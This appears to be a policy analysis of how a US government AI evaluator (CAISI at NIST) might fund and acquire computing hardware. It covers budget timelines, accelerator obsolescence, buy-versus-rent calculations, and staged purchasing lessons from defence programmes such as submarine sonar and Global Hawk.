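NIST divides the request into $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models.

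| Type of spending | Requested increase |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.08 million |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96 million |
| Services from outside government | $2.13 million |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.92 million |
| Equipment | $1.83 million |
| Grants | $0.83 million |
| Everything else | $1.30 million |

Equipment makes up $1.83 million, or 11%, of the increase. At $30,000 each, that would buy 61 accelerators, with nothing left for networking, storage or the ordinary servers that agents work in. Those accelerators would be less than half of the 128-chip cluster and could hold about four copies of a trillion-parameter model. For tests through a developer's API, the same sum would pay for about 59 runs of the 39-billion-token test, at about $31,000 each.

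Money for compute could also come from outside the equipment line. Rented cloud capacity would normally count as a service, and some of it might fall under communications and utilities. If all the money in those two lines also went to compute, the total would be $5.9 million, almost exactly what the Institute for Progress budgets for a fully equipped CAISI. This is an upper limit, because the two lines also have to cover many other things that 34 new employees need.

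The 34 posts at the core of the request include five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence, at salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. NIST assumes recruitment will take time, so it budgets for the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year.

In return, NIST promises more published reports on frontier models:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Total |
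|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 54 |
| Without the increase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

Twelve reports a year would be respectable for a small centre, but some major models need testing more than once, as Mythos did in Britain. The targets also stop rising after 2029, although the tasks worth testing are getting longer and more expensive. If its budget stayed level, CAISSI would have to get more out of each dollar to keep producing 12 reports a year.

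The measure is also poor because NIST counts published reports, and CAISSI has stopped publishing them. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News. The centre could test a dozen models in 2027 and still have a count of zero, which would leave lawmakers with no public evidence that the extra money had done anything.

### The budget calendar

The American government's fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office. The president then submits a budget to Congress. Committees in the House and the Senate write separate spending bills, the two chambers agree on one version, and the president signs it. Gates and Szakal's calendar shows that officials start on the next year's budget while Congress is still working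 on the current one.

Securing a budget is by far the longest part of an evaluator's lead time. If CAISI had realised in June 2026 that it needed a larger cluster, it would have been too late for the 2027 request, which had gone to Congress two months earlier. The House committee had already voted on its bill. The 2028 request could provide money in October 2027 at the earliest, 16 months later, and CAISI would still have to find a supplier after that.

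Congress also tends to pass spending bills late. According to Federal Budget IQ, the House passed the 2026 bill on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. Agencies then had 45 days to give the appropriations committees a spending plan. CAISI began its search for companies to host open-weight models on 24 February, about 40 days after the Senate vote. That timing fits with CAISI having waited to learn its budget, though it may be a coincidence.

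NIST's leaders could shorten the wait by moving money from other work, as the Institute for Progress suggests, but the 2026 law makes that harder. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies may not cut or redirect money from any programme named in the accompanying statement without the committees' approval, and that they had to submit such requests by July. Lawmakers also chose the projects that made up about a third of NIST's 2026 research account. NIST can probably still find a few million dollars for servers, but it has less freedom to move money than the size of the account implies, and little late in the year.

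Britain's arrangements are steadier. UK AISI says its funding comes with "long-term resourcing commitments", and British departments get their budgets for several years at a time. A change of government can still undo such plans suddenly, as happened with the Edinburgh supercomputer.

### Where the 2027 money stands

By early December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not passed CAISSI's 2027 budget.

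The House Appropriations Committee quickly approved its commerce, justice and science bill, voting 32 to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and 14% less than in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal. CAISI could therefore grow only if other laboratories got less money. The administration had proposed this, with cuts of about a third each to quantum science and biotechnology.

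The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills later, on 12 November. Its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets out a bill worth $81.1 billion, up from $78 billion for 2026. The larger total may make bargaining easier, but it does not earmark anything for CAISSI. The House Science Committee's separate bill would only authorise $20 million a year, and the money would still have to come from an appropriation.

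The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate and bars new activities. Congress passed it unusually early; Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported the final vote on 1 September and an end date of 11 December, after the midterm elections. In November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported on 7 December that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal. The same day, Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026) described a House Republican proposal for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027.

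CAISI can keep working under stopgap funding. On a base of $11 million, it would have about $5.5 million for the six months to the end of March, enough to pay its staff and buy API access for many tests. It can't count on the increase, which includes money for the new posts and the equipment.

NIST may still be able to spend money that arrives late, since it carried $81 million of unspent research funds from 2025 into 2026. But the delay adds directly to the wait for hardware. If Congress passed a full budget on 31 March 2027 and again allowed 45 days for spending plans, NIST would be ready to buy in mid-May. If it signed a contract that week and matched the six months that Bristol took from contract to first use, the first test on the new machines would run in November 2027, 19 months after the request reached Congress.

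## How quickly the hardware goes out of date

Chips become outdated while an agency waits for funding. If NIST chose an accelerator when it sent its 2027 request to Congress and ran the first test on it 19 months later, the chip would lose 19 months of its useful life before NIST used it.

Defence agencies have long faced a related problem, because they keep weapons in service for decades after companies stop making the parts. The Pentagon calls this diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages, and planning around it is generally called obsolescence management. The Defense Standardization Program Office's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* defines the problem as the loss, or impending loss, of a supplier that makes or supports a needed item, raw material or piece of software.

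### From forecasting to redesign

The Department of Defense's *Management of Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022), a manual for all its programmes, sets out five steps for handling parts shortages. An office prepares a team and a plan, identifies parts at risk, decides which problems need action and when, picks a fix, and carries it out. The office starts early in a system's development and repeats the steps for as long as the system is in use.

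To forecast which parts will become unavailable, the office needs a bill of materials, which lists every part and its manufacturer. The office ranks the parts by risk and monitors the riskiest ones by asking manufacturers, collecting discontinuation notices or paying a tracking service. If a part is easy to replace, the office can wait until a problem arises. It uses predictive tools to estimate when parts still on sale will be discontinued, and passes these forecasts to the people who plan technology refresh, the replacement of hardware at set intervals.

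The aim is to find problems while cheap fixes are still available. *New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022) gives the average cost of each type of fix.

| Fix | Average cost (fiscal 2022 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Last-time purchase of enough parts for as long as the system needs them | $5,999 |
| Simple substitute part | $14,418 |
| Complex substitute part | $29,126 |
| New supplier for the same part | $301,967 |
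| New version of the part, from existing technical data | $879,821 |
| Redesign of the larger assembly | $1,252,706 |
| Redesign of a complex system, or its replacement | $11,792,758 |

The ranking of the fixes is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Most of the figures come from a 2013–14 survey, in which a single unusual case raised the average cost of a new supplier from $81,000 to $313,000. The last-time purchase also looks cheaper than it is, because the Pentagon's cost records leave out the price of the stockpiled parts. It also requires guessing future demand, and GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1990) found that such purchases did not always match later needs.

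Upgrade plans can reduce that risk. In *Strategic Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages Management and Product Roadmaps* (2022), Mandelbaum and Patterson recommend using these plans to work out how long a system will need an obsolete item. If a new radar is due in three years, the office needs only three years' supply of parts for the old one.

Offices can also design systems to make later replacement easier. The manual recommends modular systems with open interfaces, built from parts that have years of production left and good alternatives. The closest rule for computing is in *Life Cycle Sustainment Planning* by DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency. It requires programmes to include all planned refresh costs in their life-cycle cost estimates.

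### Evidence from the B-52 and the F-35

The B-52 bomber shows what happens when nobody forecasts parts shortages. The Air Force received its last one in 1962, expected the type to last 20 years and now plans to fly 76 of them until 2060. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of B-52 Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2023) found that the programme office had never had a complete list of the bomber's more than 70,000 parts. Officials relied on reports of parts that had already run out.

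The auditors looked at 16 parts that had been in short supply for more than six months. Obsolescence explained eight of the shortages, but the office's own list of obsolete parts included only five of those eight. In one case, mechanics had taken a control display unit from another aircraft 18 times since January 2022, and the Air Force did not expect new units until December 2024. The sample is small, and the office's records were too poor to show how many aircraft obsolete parts had grounded. Even a new data processor for an upgraded communications system became obsolete before the upgrade programme had handed it over for routine support.

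A planned refresh can also go badly. Technology Refresh 3 is a $1.9 billion package that gives the F-35 fighter a faster processor, more memory and new software. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that it is about three years behind schedule, partly because the processor's design was immature. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 in 2023. The refresh was the main cause, although other parts were also in short supply. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft that were not ready for combat and was withholding about $5 million for each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* adds that Air Force officials partly blamed such aircraft for a fall in readiness in 2025.

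GAO treats this refresh as an upgrade in capability rather than a fix for obsolete parts, so its cost is weak evidence about obsolescence in general and better evidence of the risk in replacing a working computer with a new custom design. An evaluator can avoid most of that risk by buying servers that other customers already use.

Keeping old systems is expensive too. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) reports that 14 of the 36 weapon systems the Pentagon reviewed had critical growth in support costs, defined as at least 25% above the latest independent estimate or at least 50% above the original one. Longer service lives were a common cause, though GAO does not separate the cost of obsolete parts.

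### How accelerators age

Nvidia has launched a new generation of accelerators about every two years since 2020. At that rate, six generations could pass in the time a major weapon programme takes to deliver a capability, which now averages over 12 years, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

Accelerators also go out of date differently from weapons. Weapons tend to remain in use after manufacturers stop making their parts. An accelerator may work perfectly, with identical replacements still on sale, but cost too much per token or have too little memory to test a new model well.

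Older hardware may also lose software support. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100, an accelerator from 2017, from the new version of CUDA, its main programming software. Owners can keep using the old version, but software for new models will gradually stop working with it. Hardware can run into trouble sooner if a new model uses a number format it doesn't support. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 in an eight-bit format that Nvidia's H100 handles directly and its older A100 does not. The owner of an A100 could convert the weights to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they need, or use workarounds that run somewhat slower.

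Rental prices give a rough idea of what customers think each generation is worth. The A100 price below comes from Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing. The H100 price is a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the other two are implied prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). All four date from mid-October to late November 2026, but they were calculated differently, so only large differences between them are informative.

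| Accelerator | Launched | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent per hour for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | $1.49 | $1.86 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | $2.74 | $3.43 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 180 GB | $9.52 | $5.29 |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | $10.85 | $3.77 |

Six years after its launch, the A100 still rents for more than half the price of an H100. The newest chips cost much more per hour, but the B300 costs only about 10% more than the H100 per gigabyte of memory. The B300 may therefore be good value for an evaluator that mainly needs to fit a large model into as few servers as possible.

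Older chips have kept their value better than most people expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, the market had expected H100 rents to fall sharply as newer chips arrived. Some customers renewed at their original rate from two or three years earlier, and some took contracts to 2028, when the H100 will be six years old. These contracts make it look reasonable for cloud companies to spread the cost of their chips over six years, a practice financial analysts had criticised. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells market data, so it benefits from interest in this market, but other price series also show strong demand.

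*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares advertised prices for chips grouped by release year, from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for chips released in 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For chips from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Monthly changes in the mix of listings affect these medians, but age still seems to reduce a chip's value eventually, even during a shortage.

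These prices probably overstate how long a chip stays useful to an evaluator. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s can still offer the best value for training, while the largest models run best on newer systems that link 72 accelerators. Old chips therefore fall behind first in work such as hosting a large model for testing. The investor Tunguz noted in spring 2026 that the B200's premium over the previous generation had grown from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, and linked the demand to models that need more memory. Isambard-AI's chips belong to the H100's generation, which was about three years old when the full machine opened.

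A two-year wait for installation would waste a third of a six-year useful life, rather than half of the four years assumed earlier.

Much more capacity is on the way. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using frontier models. The longest test priced earlier needs only 230 simultaneous attempts. But new supply helps an evaluator only if someone hasn't already reserved it. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers sign four- and five-year contracts for tens of thousands of accelerators at a time, and that in early 2026 customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. If supply eventually overtakes demand, old chips could lose value quickly, and today's rents would be a poor guide to their useful life.

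### Defence methods an evaluator can use

Forecasting also works well for AI evaluators, who have to track a few chips rather than thousands of parts, along with the size of new models and the dates when software support ends. They can also compare the cost per token on their own machines with the cost on rented ones. If the largest open-weight models double in size, evaluators can see months ahead that they will need more memory for the next one.

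Evaluators can also use a refresh budget, and it may be the most useful practice for them to copy. An evaluator that asks only for the price of its first cluster will have to seek more money when the chips fall behind. If it includes the replacement in the original request, as DISA's rule requires for defence computing, lawmakers at least know the full cost from the start, though Congress still has to provide the money each year.

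Open interfaces make hardware easier to replace. If an evaluator writes its tests for one company's chips or one developer's API, it will have to rewrite them when it changes supplier. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, can run the same test through a developer's API or on a model that the evaluator hosts. An evaluator could then switch to AMD accelerators during an Nvidia shortage without redesigning its tests, though it would still have to check that the model behaves the same way on the new chips.

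Stockpiling works poorly for AI accelerators. They fall behind newer ones while in storage, whereas a spare bomber part does the same job after ten years on a shelf. Keeping a few spares for repairs makes sense, especially in a classified system, where a new type of chip may need a fresh security review. An evaluator that bought extra H100s in October 2025 would have avoided a large rise in rents, but only by using them, so this is a reason to buy early rather than to stockpile.

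Redesign hardly applies, because evaluators don't design accelerators. When a chip falls behind, they replace the whole server.

### Four years with $6 million

An evaluator can deal with ageing by buying everything at once, buying in stages or renting. Suppose it has $6 million for four years, about a quarter of what the Institute for Progress would spend on compute for an equipped CAISI over that time. The comparison below rests on five assumptions:

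- An accelerator costs $40,000 to install, of which $30,000 is for the chip and $10,000 for its share of the server and network.
- Power, space and repairs cost $5,000 per accelerator per year.
- The evaluator uses its own machines 60% of the time.
- Each year, new accelerators do 30% more work for the same purchase price.
- Renting costs $3.53 an hour, the median advertised H100 rate in mid-October, and the price stays flat. The evaluator pays only for the hours it uses.

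One unit of work is what today's accelerator does in a year of constant use.

If the evaluator buys everything now, each accelerator costs $60,000 over the four years, so it can afford 100. They do 100 × 4 × 0.6 = 240 units of work.

If the evaluator spends $3 million now, it gets 50 accelerators, which do 120 units over four years. Accelerators it buys two years later need only two years of running costs, so each costs $50,000 in total and the other $3 million pays for 60. These are 1.3² = 1.69 times as fast as the first 50 and do 60 × 2 × 1.69 × 0.6 ≈ 122 units, which brings the total to 242.

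If it rents, $6 million pays for about 1.7 million hours, or 194 units.

| Change to the assumptions | Buy once | Buy in two halves | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 240 | 242 | 194 |
| Machines in use 40% of the time | 160 | 161 | 194 |
| New chips improve 15% a year | 240 | 215 | 194 |
| New chips improve 50% a year | 240 | 282 | 194 |
| Second purchase comes a year late | 240 | 208 | 194 |
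| Rent is $2.74 an hour | 240 | 242 | 250 |
| Rent is $5.97 an hour | 240 | 242 | 115 |
| Renters get 30% more work per dollar each year | 240 | 242 | 300 |

Whether buying is cheaper than renting depends on the rental price and how heavily the hardware is used. At a rental price of $3.53 an hour, buying becomes cheaper once the evaluator keeps its machines busy a little under half the time. That would be hard for an evaluator that works only around major releases, but realistic if researchers use the machines between releases. At $2.74 an hour, the evaluator would have to keep them busy 62% of the time.

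A low rent often requires a long commitment, because most rentals run for six months or more. An evaluator that paid $2.74 for every hour of the year but used 60% of them would get only 150 units. Amazon charges the $5.97 rate for H100s that customers prepay for a fixed period, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Prepaying suits a planned test, but owning is cheaper for anyone who uses the machines more than 29% of the time.

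Whether to split the purchase depends on how much performance improves each year. The break-even point is 29% a year, so the two plans are almost equal in the base case. Past trends can't settle the choice. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses theoretical peak speeds and purchase prices, and leaves out electricity, cooling and software improvements. A government may also struggle to make the second purchase on time. The staged plan loses 34 units if that purchase is a year late, and in the United States it would probably need a new appropriation.

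The two approaches also differ in when they provide computing power. Buying once gives the evaluator the equivalent of 100 of today's accelerators for all four years. Buying in stages gives it the equivalent of 50 for the first two years and about 151 for the last two. If tests keep growing, the extra capacity arrives when the evaluator needs it most. The evaluator also ends the four years with 60 accelerators that are only two years old. But in the first two years, it might be unable to host a very large model.

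Renting gives an evaluator more accelerators in busy weeks. With $1.5 million a year, at $3.53 an hour per accelerator, it could run six two-week tests on about 210 accelerators each, twice as many as it would own if it bought once. But accelerators are hard to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely.

Higher purchase prices would also favour renting. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory became expensive, server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen. If the four-year cost of an accelerator rose by about a quarter, from $60,000 to $74,000, renting at $3.53 would cost the same as buying once.

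On these numbers, an evaluator with steady work should own as many accelerators as it can keep busy at least half the time, and rent more for major releases. An evaluator that tests only a few models a year should rent all of its accelerators.

### Work for older chips

An evaluator that buys new accelerators can keep the old ones. At $5,000 a year, an old accelerator costs about $0.57 an hour if it runs constantly, while an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour. The old chip is worth keeping if it does at least 21% as much work per hour as an H100 and there is enough work to keep it running.

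The case for renting an old chip is weaker. Akash Network points out that an H100 costs about 83% more per hour than an A100, so it is cheaper only if it finishes the job more than about 1.83 times as fast. The H100 will often be that much faster on work that mainly involves reading long texts.

Grading is a good use for an evaluator's old chips. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single 80 GB accelerator at one byte per parameter, so dozens of copies can grade transcripts separately without the fast links between chips that a frontier model needs. Old servers can also host the simulated computers in which agents work, because they have ordinary processors and memory as well as accelerators. Buying a GPU server for that job would be wasteful, but using one the evaluator already owns costs little more than the electricity.

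Old chips can also run smaller open-weight models for research on safeguards, or let staff rehearse a test before a frontier model arrives. They can keep last year's open models available in an unchanged set-up, so that the evaluator can compare new results with old ones. Staff can do much of this work between releases.

Space and power limit how many old servers an evaluator can keep. Nvidia rates its eight-accelerator servers at about 6.5 kilowatts with A100s, 10.2 with H100s and 14.3 with B200s. A secure room with only 100 kilowatts could run about 15 of the A100 servers or seven of the B200 ones, so keeping two or three old servers there may mean doing without a new one. An evaluator should also move confidential weights off any machine that no longer gets security updates, even if its chips are still fast enough.

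## Whether buying in successive versions keeps capacity current

Under the earlier assumptions, an evaluator gets about as much work for its money whether it buys all its accelerators now or buys half now and half in two years. Buying in stages is worthwhile only if the later purchases arrive on time and the new machines work with the old ones. The Pentagon has long bought in stages, and for some years it called the method spiral development.

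### What the term meant

Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* let the Pentagon run major weapon programmes as spiral development. Under section 803, such a programme is split into separate phases, or spirals, and each phase produces a prototype that forces could use in the field. The programme cannot buy in quantity until it has met specific performance targets with "measurable exit criteria". Its plan has to justify splitting the work, set goals for overall cost and schedule, describe the tests, and limit how many prototypes it may build first. The Senate had wanted a three-year pilot, but the final law made the permission permanent and limited it to major programmes.

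For an evaluator, the most important difference between spiral and incremental development is whether the final requirements are known at the start. In spiral development, according to the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (May 2003), officials know what capability they want but work out the final requirements through demonstrations and user feedback. In incremental development, they know the final requirement from the start and reach it in several steps. An evaluator that has settled on 128 accelerators and buys 32 a year is buying incrementally. One that knows only that it must be able to test every major model, however large models become, is closer to spiral development.

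A companion directive, the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2003), made spiral development the preferred process. A later version of the directive replaced "spiral" with "incremental" in that sentence. The department also dropped the term from the main instruction, *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2008), when it reissued that document in December 2008. Researchers were still studying the method at the time. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2008) had published *Using Spiral Development to Reduce Acquisition Cycle Times* three months earlier.

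The most likely reason for the change is that open-ended programmes are hard to control. Without a final requirement, nobody can estimate a programme's full cost or easily say that it has failed. GAO had already warned that without measurable criteria at each stage, the department risked relying on "overly optimistic assumptions".

Buying in successive versions continued after its earlier name fell out of use. In 2009 Congress amended the definition of a major programme so that its cost includes all planned "increments or spirals" (U.S. Code, 2015), which stops an office from escaping the rules by splitting one purchase into several. A later law created two pathways, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, that aim to deliver within about five years. The U.S. Code (2019) exempts both from the rules for major programmes. Testing has to keep up with these schedules, and the Pentagon's test office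 sponsored research on how to do this (Freeman and Kerr, *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, 2023). The office also plans to draw on data from early releases already in use, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### Submarine sonar

In the mid-1990s the US Navy realised that other countries' submarines had become too quiet for its sonar. A conventional replacement would have taken ten years or more and cost more than the Navy could afford. It instead started a programme called Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006), a case study for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the programme.

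The Navy kept the underwater sensors and replaced the computers behind them. It separated the software from the hardware with middleware, a layer that lets the same program run on different processors, so it could update the two separately. It chose new commercial processors every two years and finished a new software version every year. Any one submarine got new software about every two years and new processors about every four. Early on, crews were limited to one display for the towed sonar while engineers split the old system into parts.

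Small firms, universities and government laboratories competed to supply the software. The Navy tried each candidate on recordings of real submarines, then tested the combined system in the laboratory and at sea. A group of experts that included sailors judged the results. A supplier that fell behind schedule had to wait for the next version. Johnson was deputy manager of the office that ran the programme. In *The A-RCI Process Leadership and Management Principles*, Johnson (2004) gives much of the credit to competition, cheap commercial processors and quick feedback from crews.

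Processing power rose sevenfold within 18 months, and its cost fell to a sixtieth of what custom processors had cost. Preliminary Navy figures put the lifetime cost of the new system at about a fifth of the old one's. Boudreau also reproduces a Navy comparison of how well operators found submarines:

| | Old system | 1998 software | 2000 software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful detections | 23% | 49% | 87% |
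| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Time of first detection | – | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |

These results come from recordings. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, was less positive about the sonar's performance at sea. In its review of the sonar for 2008, DOT&E reported that eight of the 11 submarines due to get the 2006 software already had it, although the Navy had not finished testing it. The office had too little data to tell whether the yearly versions helped, and test results came too late to shape the next version. In 2010 DOT&E thought the updates seemed to improve technical performance but still could not measure the gain. According to DOT&E, a November 2012 report found no change in the areas tested.

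By 2018 the Navy was updating software every two years instead of every year, and DOT&E found that the 2013 version performed better than the 2011 one. But testing fell behind again. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) covers two versions that the Navy began installing in August 2019 and November 2020. The office lacked the data for even a preliminary assessment of either, mainly because submarines were rarely available for testing.

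The evidence on hardware is much better. DOT&E concluded in 2006 that regular replacements had kept the Navy from relying on obsolete computers, and the replacements continued for many years. *Lockheed Martin prepares to upgrade Navy submarine sonar* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017) reports a $130.8 million contract from 2017 that covers engineering for hardware updates 18 to 20. The programme therefore shows that a government can keep computers current for two decades by buying in versions, though it is weaker evidence that each version did the job better than the one before.

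### Global Hawk

Global Hawk, a large Air Force drone that photographs the ground from about 60,000 feet, also began with a plan to buy in versions. In March 2001 the Air Force intended to buy 63 aircraft over about 20 years, starting with a basic model much like the demonstrators it had already flown. It would add better sensors to the same airframe as they became ready.

A year later the Pentagon changed the plan, adding a new model that could carry 50% more and shortening the purchasing schedule to 11 years. Engineers had expected to build on the first model, but the two ended up with only about 10% in common. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) compares the original plan with the programme three years later.

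| | March 2001 | March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 63 | 51 |
| Development cost | $906 million | $2,588 million |
| Total cost per aircraft | $85.6 million | $123.2 million |
| Purchase cost per aircraft | $70.8 million | $69.6 million |
| Highest request in one year | $353 million | $781 million |

The total cost per aircraft rose by 44% even though the purchase cost fell slightly. Almost all of the rise came from development, which cost nearly three times as much and was spread over fewer aircraft.

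GAO mainly objected that the Air Force was developing and producing the new model at the same time. The Air Force planned to pay for 20 of the 44 larger aircraft before completing their first full operational tests. It was buying the larger aircraft to carry two advanced sensors, but would not finish testing those sensors until 2009 and 2011, by which time it would have built or ordered the whole fleet. One sensor was already heavier than the design allowed, which left no room for later additions.

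The Pentagon rejected GAO's advice to pause most purchases, replying that it was managing the risks and that GAO's approach would take more time and money. A representative of the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, also defended the changes, calling the aircraft's evolution during production a strength (Mullen, 2006, *Northrop Grumman Defends Global Hawk Cost*). Early Global Hawks were useful in Afghanistan and Iraq long before the programme had settled on a final design, which gives this view some support, but they were demonstrators that predated the 2001 programme, not aircraft that changed during production. In 2007 the programme needed a new baseline after a critical breach of the legal limits on cost growth, according to IDA (2011), a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

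GAO thought the 2001 plan had followed the idea of buying in versions and the 2002 plan had abandoned it, so GAO did not blame the idea itself.

### What separated the two

| | Sonar | Global Hawk after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Processors already on sale | Main sensors still in development |
| Interfaces | Middleware let software move to new processors | New airframe, with sensors competing for space, weight and power |
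| Funding | Smaller, fairly level sums every year | Sharp peaks, up to three times the earlier plan |
| Tests between versions | Laboratory and sea trials of each version, though full operational tests often ran late | Nearly half the new fleet paid for before operational tests |

Two programmes are too few to prove that these conditions decide the outcome, and these two also differed in other ways. The sonar programme had unusually determined leaders, and the Navy could replace a disappointing processor four years later, while the Air Force would fly an unsuitable aircraft for decades.

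An evaluator's position is much closer to the Navy's. It can buy accelerators that other customers already use and replace a poor choice within a few years. Its interfaces depend on how it writes its software. *Spiral Acquisition of Software-Intensive Systems of Systems* (Basili, Boehm and Brown, 2004) warns that designers who give up ease of change for small gains in speed make rapid change impossible. An evaluator would make that trade if it tuned its tests to one company's chips, but it can avoid this by using software such as UK AISI's Inspect.

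Steady funding is the condition an evaluator is least likely to meet, at least in the United States.

### A staged plan for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has $1.5 million a year for compute, which matches the $6 million over four years in the earlier comparison. It starts with three servers of eight accelerators each and adds two servers every year. Each year it also prepays a cloud company for three two-week bookings of 64 accelerators. As in the earlier comparison, an accelerator costs $40,000 to install and $5,000 a year to run, or $5.97 an hour to rent with prepayment. Each year's new accelerators also do 30% more work than the previous year's for the same price.

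| Year | Accelerators owned | Equivalent in today's accelerators | Owned machines | Rented reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | $1.08 million | $0.39 million | $1.47 million |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | $0.84 million | $0.39 million | $1.23 million |
| 3 | 56 | 72 | $0.92 million | $0.39 million | $1.31 million |
| 4 | 72 | 107 | $1.00 million | $0.39 million | $1.39 million |

The plan leaves about $620,000 over the four years for adapting software and for security reviews. It provides less total computing than spending the $6 million on chips at the start, about 178 units compared with 240 on the earlier measure. But the evaluator has 88 accelerators in its busiest weeks of the first year, and its chips are never more than a year old in later years.

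Section 803 suggests a useful rule for the yearly additions. The evaluator first buys one server of the new type, with an option in the contract to buy a second. It uses the option only if the first server passes tests the evaluator wrote beforehand. The server might have to complete a full evaluation without a fault, match the old machines' results on a model both can run, and cost less per token than they do. If the new type fails, the evaluator has only one disappointing server and can spend the rest of that year's money on renting.

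An evaluator should also check how busy its existing machines are before buying more, because renting is cheaper if they mostly sit idle.

### One model under the plan

In the plan's first year, a developer lets the evaluator host a trillion-parameter model for 30 days before release. On the first day, staff load the weights onto two of the three servers and run a few familiar tasks to check that the model works. Over the next three days, they make short runs and find that one copy of the model would need 40 days to finish the 780 attempts priced earlier, each of which can use up to 50 million tokens.

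On day 5 the staff start using the rented reserve. Its 64 accelerators hold four more copies, and the five copies together finish the work in eight days, by the end of day 12. The third owned server grades transcripts as they arrive. The booking lasts until day 18, so the staff can repeat doubtful attempts and give the hardest tasks more tokens. They report on day 21. If the developer then sends a newer version, the staff have nine days to rerun a selection of the tasks.

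This schedule works only if the evaluator prepared the reserve in advance. The cloud company must have guaranteed the dates or agreed to provide the machines at short notice, and the security review must be complete. The developer must also agree to put its weights on the cloud machines. If it refuses, the single copy on the evaluator's own servers can complete only half the attempts in 20 days, and the evaluator has to choose which half is more important to run. If a closed model stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator would need its own machines only for grading.

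The test also helps the evaluator plan its next purchase. Suppose staff learn that the developer's next model will have 1.5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights need 1,500 GB of memory, so the 16 accelerators due in the second year must have at least 94 GB each, and more to hold the history of each task. Leaving the final requirement open lets the evaluator specify that larger memory. An evaluator that had fixed its specification for four years at the start might have bought another 16 accelerators with 80 GB each, which could not have held the model.

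### Objections to the plan

The plan needs money every year, and Congress often fails to provide it on time. Boudreau found the same problem with the Navy's sonar, which needed steady funding for development, production and support all at once, while defence budgets usually pay for one after another. An evaluator can reduce the risk by putting the yearly purchase in its base budget, because under a stopgap law a purchase that repeats last year's is more likely to be funded than a sudden request for a large cluster. If the evaluator still cannot buy anything in the third year, its capacity in the fourth falls by about a quarter, to the equivalent of 80 of today's accelerators, which is more than three times what it started with.

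That reply does not help with the first purchase, which is a new activity and needs a real appropriation. And if officials doubt the money will last, they should buy as much as they can use while they have it.

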